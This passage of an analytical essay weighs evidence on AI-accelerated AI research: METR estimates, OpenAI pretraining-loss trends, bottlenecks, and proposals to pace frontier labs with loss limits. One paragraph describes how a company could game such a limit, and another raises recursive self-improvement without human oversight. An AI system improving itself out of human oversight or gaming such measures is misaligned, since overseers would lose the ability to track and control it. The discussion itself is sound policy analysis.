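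The last two rows show how sensitive these dates are. The change between August and November came after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### The case for speed

The strongest reason to expect rapid change is that better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in efficiency lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. Progress then speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down if it takes more, even with AI doing all the work.

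METR guessed that about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up was due to AI. If the causes multiply, AI alone makes progress $2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$ times as fast. METR's full range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of this size is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. A few months earlier, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* had found that AI's contribution to research was behind that scenario.

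Data from OpenAI also suggest an acceleration. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the test records the probability it gave to the fourth. Over $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

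$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A lower loss means better prediction, and these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

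In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a set of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, the loss would take a little over five months to fall from 0.76 to the middle of that range, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

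### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

The sevenfold figure compares a burst of progress with an unusually slow period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the mathematics model in 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, only about twice the rate in the slow period.

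gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it fixed the problem, in about March 2026, it could use all of this at once. This fits the timing well. If it is right, the fast rate should slow down when OpenAI has used up the backlog, so the losses of its next two or three models will be informative.

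Anthropic's acceleration has a similar alternative explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's general capabilities index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic may have made the same change in training later, which would explain why its progress doubled in speed in late 2025.

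Epoch AI's results fit this account, since the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

Neither explanation rules out a real contribution from AI. Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argues in another METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But more productive researchers don't guarantee fast progress, and in spring 2026 Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the gains were noticeable but probably too small for a large acceleration.

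Pretraining loss also measures only part of an agent's capability. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

### The case for delay

However many AI agents are doing research, they have to share the same chips, so they can't run every experiment they propose at full scale. According to outside estimates quoted by gw, the largest training runs take three to four months each, which leaves time for only six to eight in a row during 2027 and 2028. Small experiments are much faster, but their results don't always hold in large models.

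Some improvements to algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended partly on growth in computing power, in which case it would slow down if AI researchers had a fixed supply. Davidson thinks this is a small obstacle, because companies probably measure their algorithms' efficiency every few months, and computing power grows little in that time. He also asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

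Better data may be as hard to automate as better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Improved data made training 12 times as efficient, and improved models made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total efficiency gain. AI can help to filter and write training data, so rapid automation is still possible, but an agent that only invents better algorithms would be working on the smaller source of progress. The experiment was tiny by current standards, and the balance may differ for frontier models.

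There are also few scorers for the most important work. Another note on METR's list, from March 2026, found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Research ideas are harder to check than code. On RSI Bench, the best agent closed less than a third of the gap to a perfect score, and the ignition test found no clear advantage in using an improved agent to make the improvements.

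### Proposals to slow AI down

A deliberate slowdown could also make forecasts for 2027 wrong. Pachocki proposes that AI companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and agree not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and supported shared measures to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan's main reservation is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a loss limit while its agents kept improving.

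Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models rose by 6.9 points a year when pretraining loss stayed the same, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If closed models behave in the same way, progress would therefore slow by at most half if pretraining loss stopped falling. If that happened at the start of 2027 and the pace did halve, a milestone due at the end of that year would arrive at the end of 2028.

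The actual delay could be shorter. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think current pretraining may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. Researchers could also keep discovering better training methods without using them, and progress would then jump when somebody lifted or broke the limit. A company could even cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z, which would give it an infinitely bad loss on ordinary text but could leave it very capable. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into algorithms and an independent judge.

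### What would settle the question by the end of 2028

**Games.** Self-play agents have beaten the best humans at Stratego and Generals.io. The remaining test is a big-budget game played under its normal rules, with little engineering by people. An AI system would pass by practising in such a game, or building a player for it, and then beating the top-ranked humans with one frozen version. In a two-player game, an agent that wins 60% of the time needs about 100 games to show that it is probably better than its opponent. The Slay the Spire 2 prediction is a good model for such a forecast because it specifies the game, the standard of human play and the amount of practice, and excludes training on guides. However, it requires only a comparable win rate, and surpassing humans would require a higher one.

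**Tool use.** The evidence would be convincing if an agent worked in a real job for a month and then did better than leading professionals on new projects, as judged by clients who didn't know who had done the work. A copy of the same model without the month's notes and tools should do worse on the same projects. The State of AI Report's prediction about failure rates covers the comparison with the copy but not the one with professionals. The Remote Labor Index compares agents with ordinary professionals, who still do better work than the best agent on most projects.

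**Science.** AI has already surpassed people by proving theorems that nobody had proved, but whether an agent can choose its own questions and get better at research from one project to the next is still open. For AI research, a contest that gave AI and human teams equal time and computing would test this if the human teams were among the best in the field and independent experts judged the results without knowing who produced them. The AI team would then do a second project with and without its records from the first, to show whether those records improved its work. In a laboratory science, another group would also have to reproduce the finding, so a test that must finish by 2028 would be easier in fields with quick experiments.

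Several well-known forecasts cannot be clearly confirmed or refuted. One of the State of AI Report's open predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed test, so the publishers will have to devise their own test when they grade the prediction. OpenAI's suggestion that an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027 is compatible with any outcome. The Superhuman AI Researcher is better defined, but the definition depends on whether a company would rather fire all its humans or give up all its AI, a choice no company will have to make. Outsiders would have to rely on estimates of how much each contributes, and METR's current estimate for one company already ranges from 1.3 to 3.
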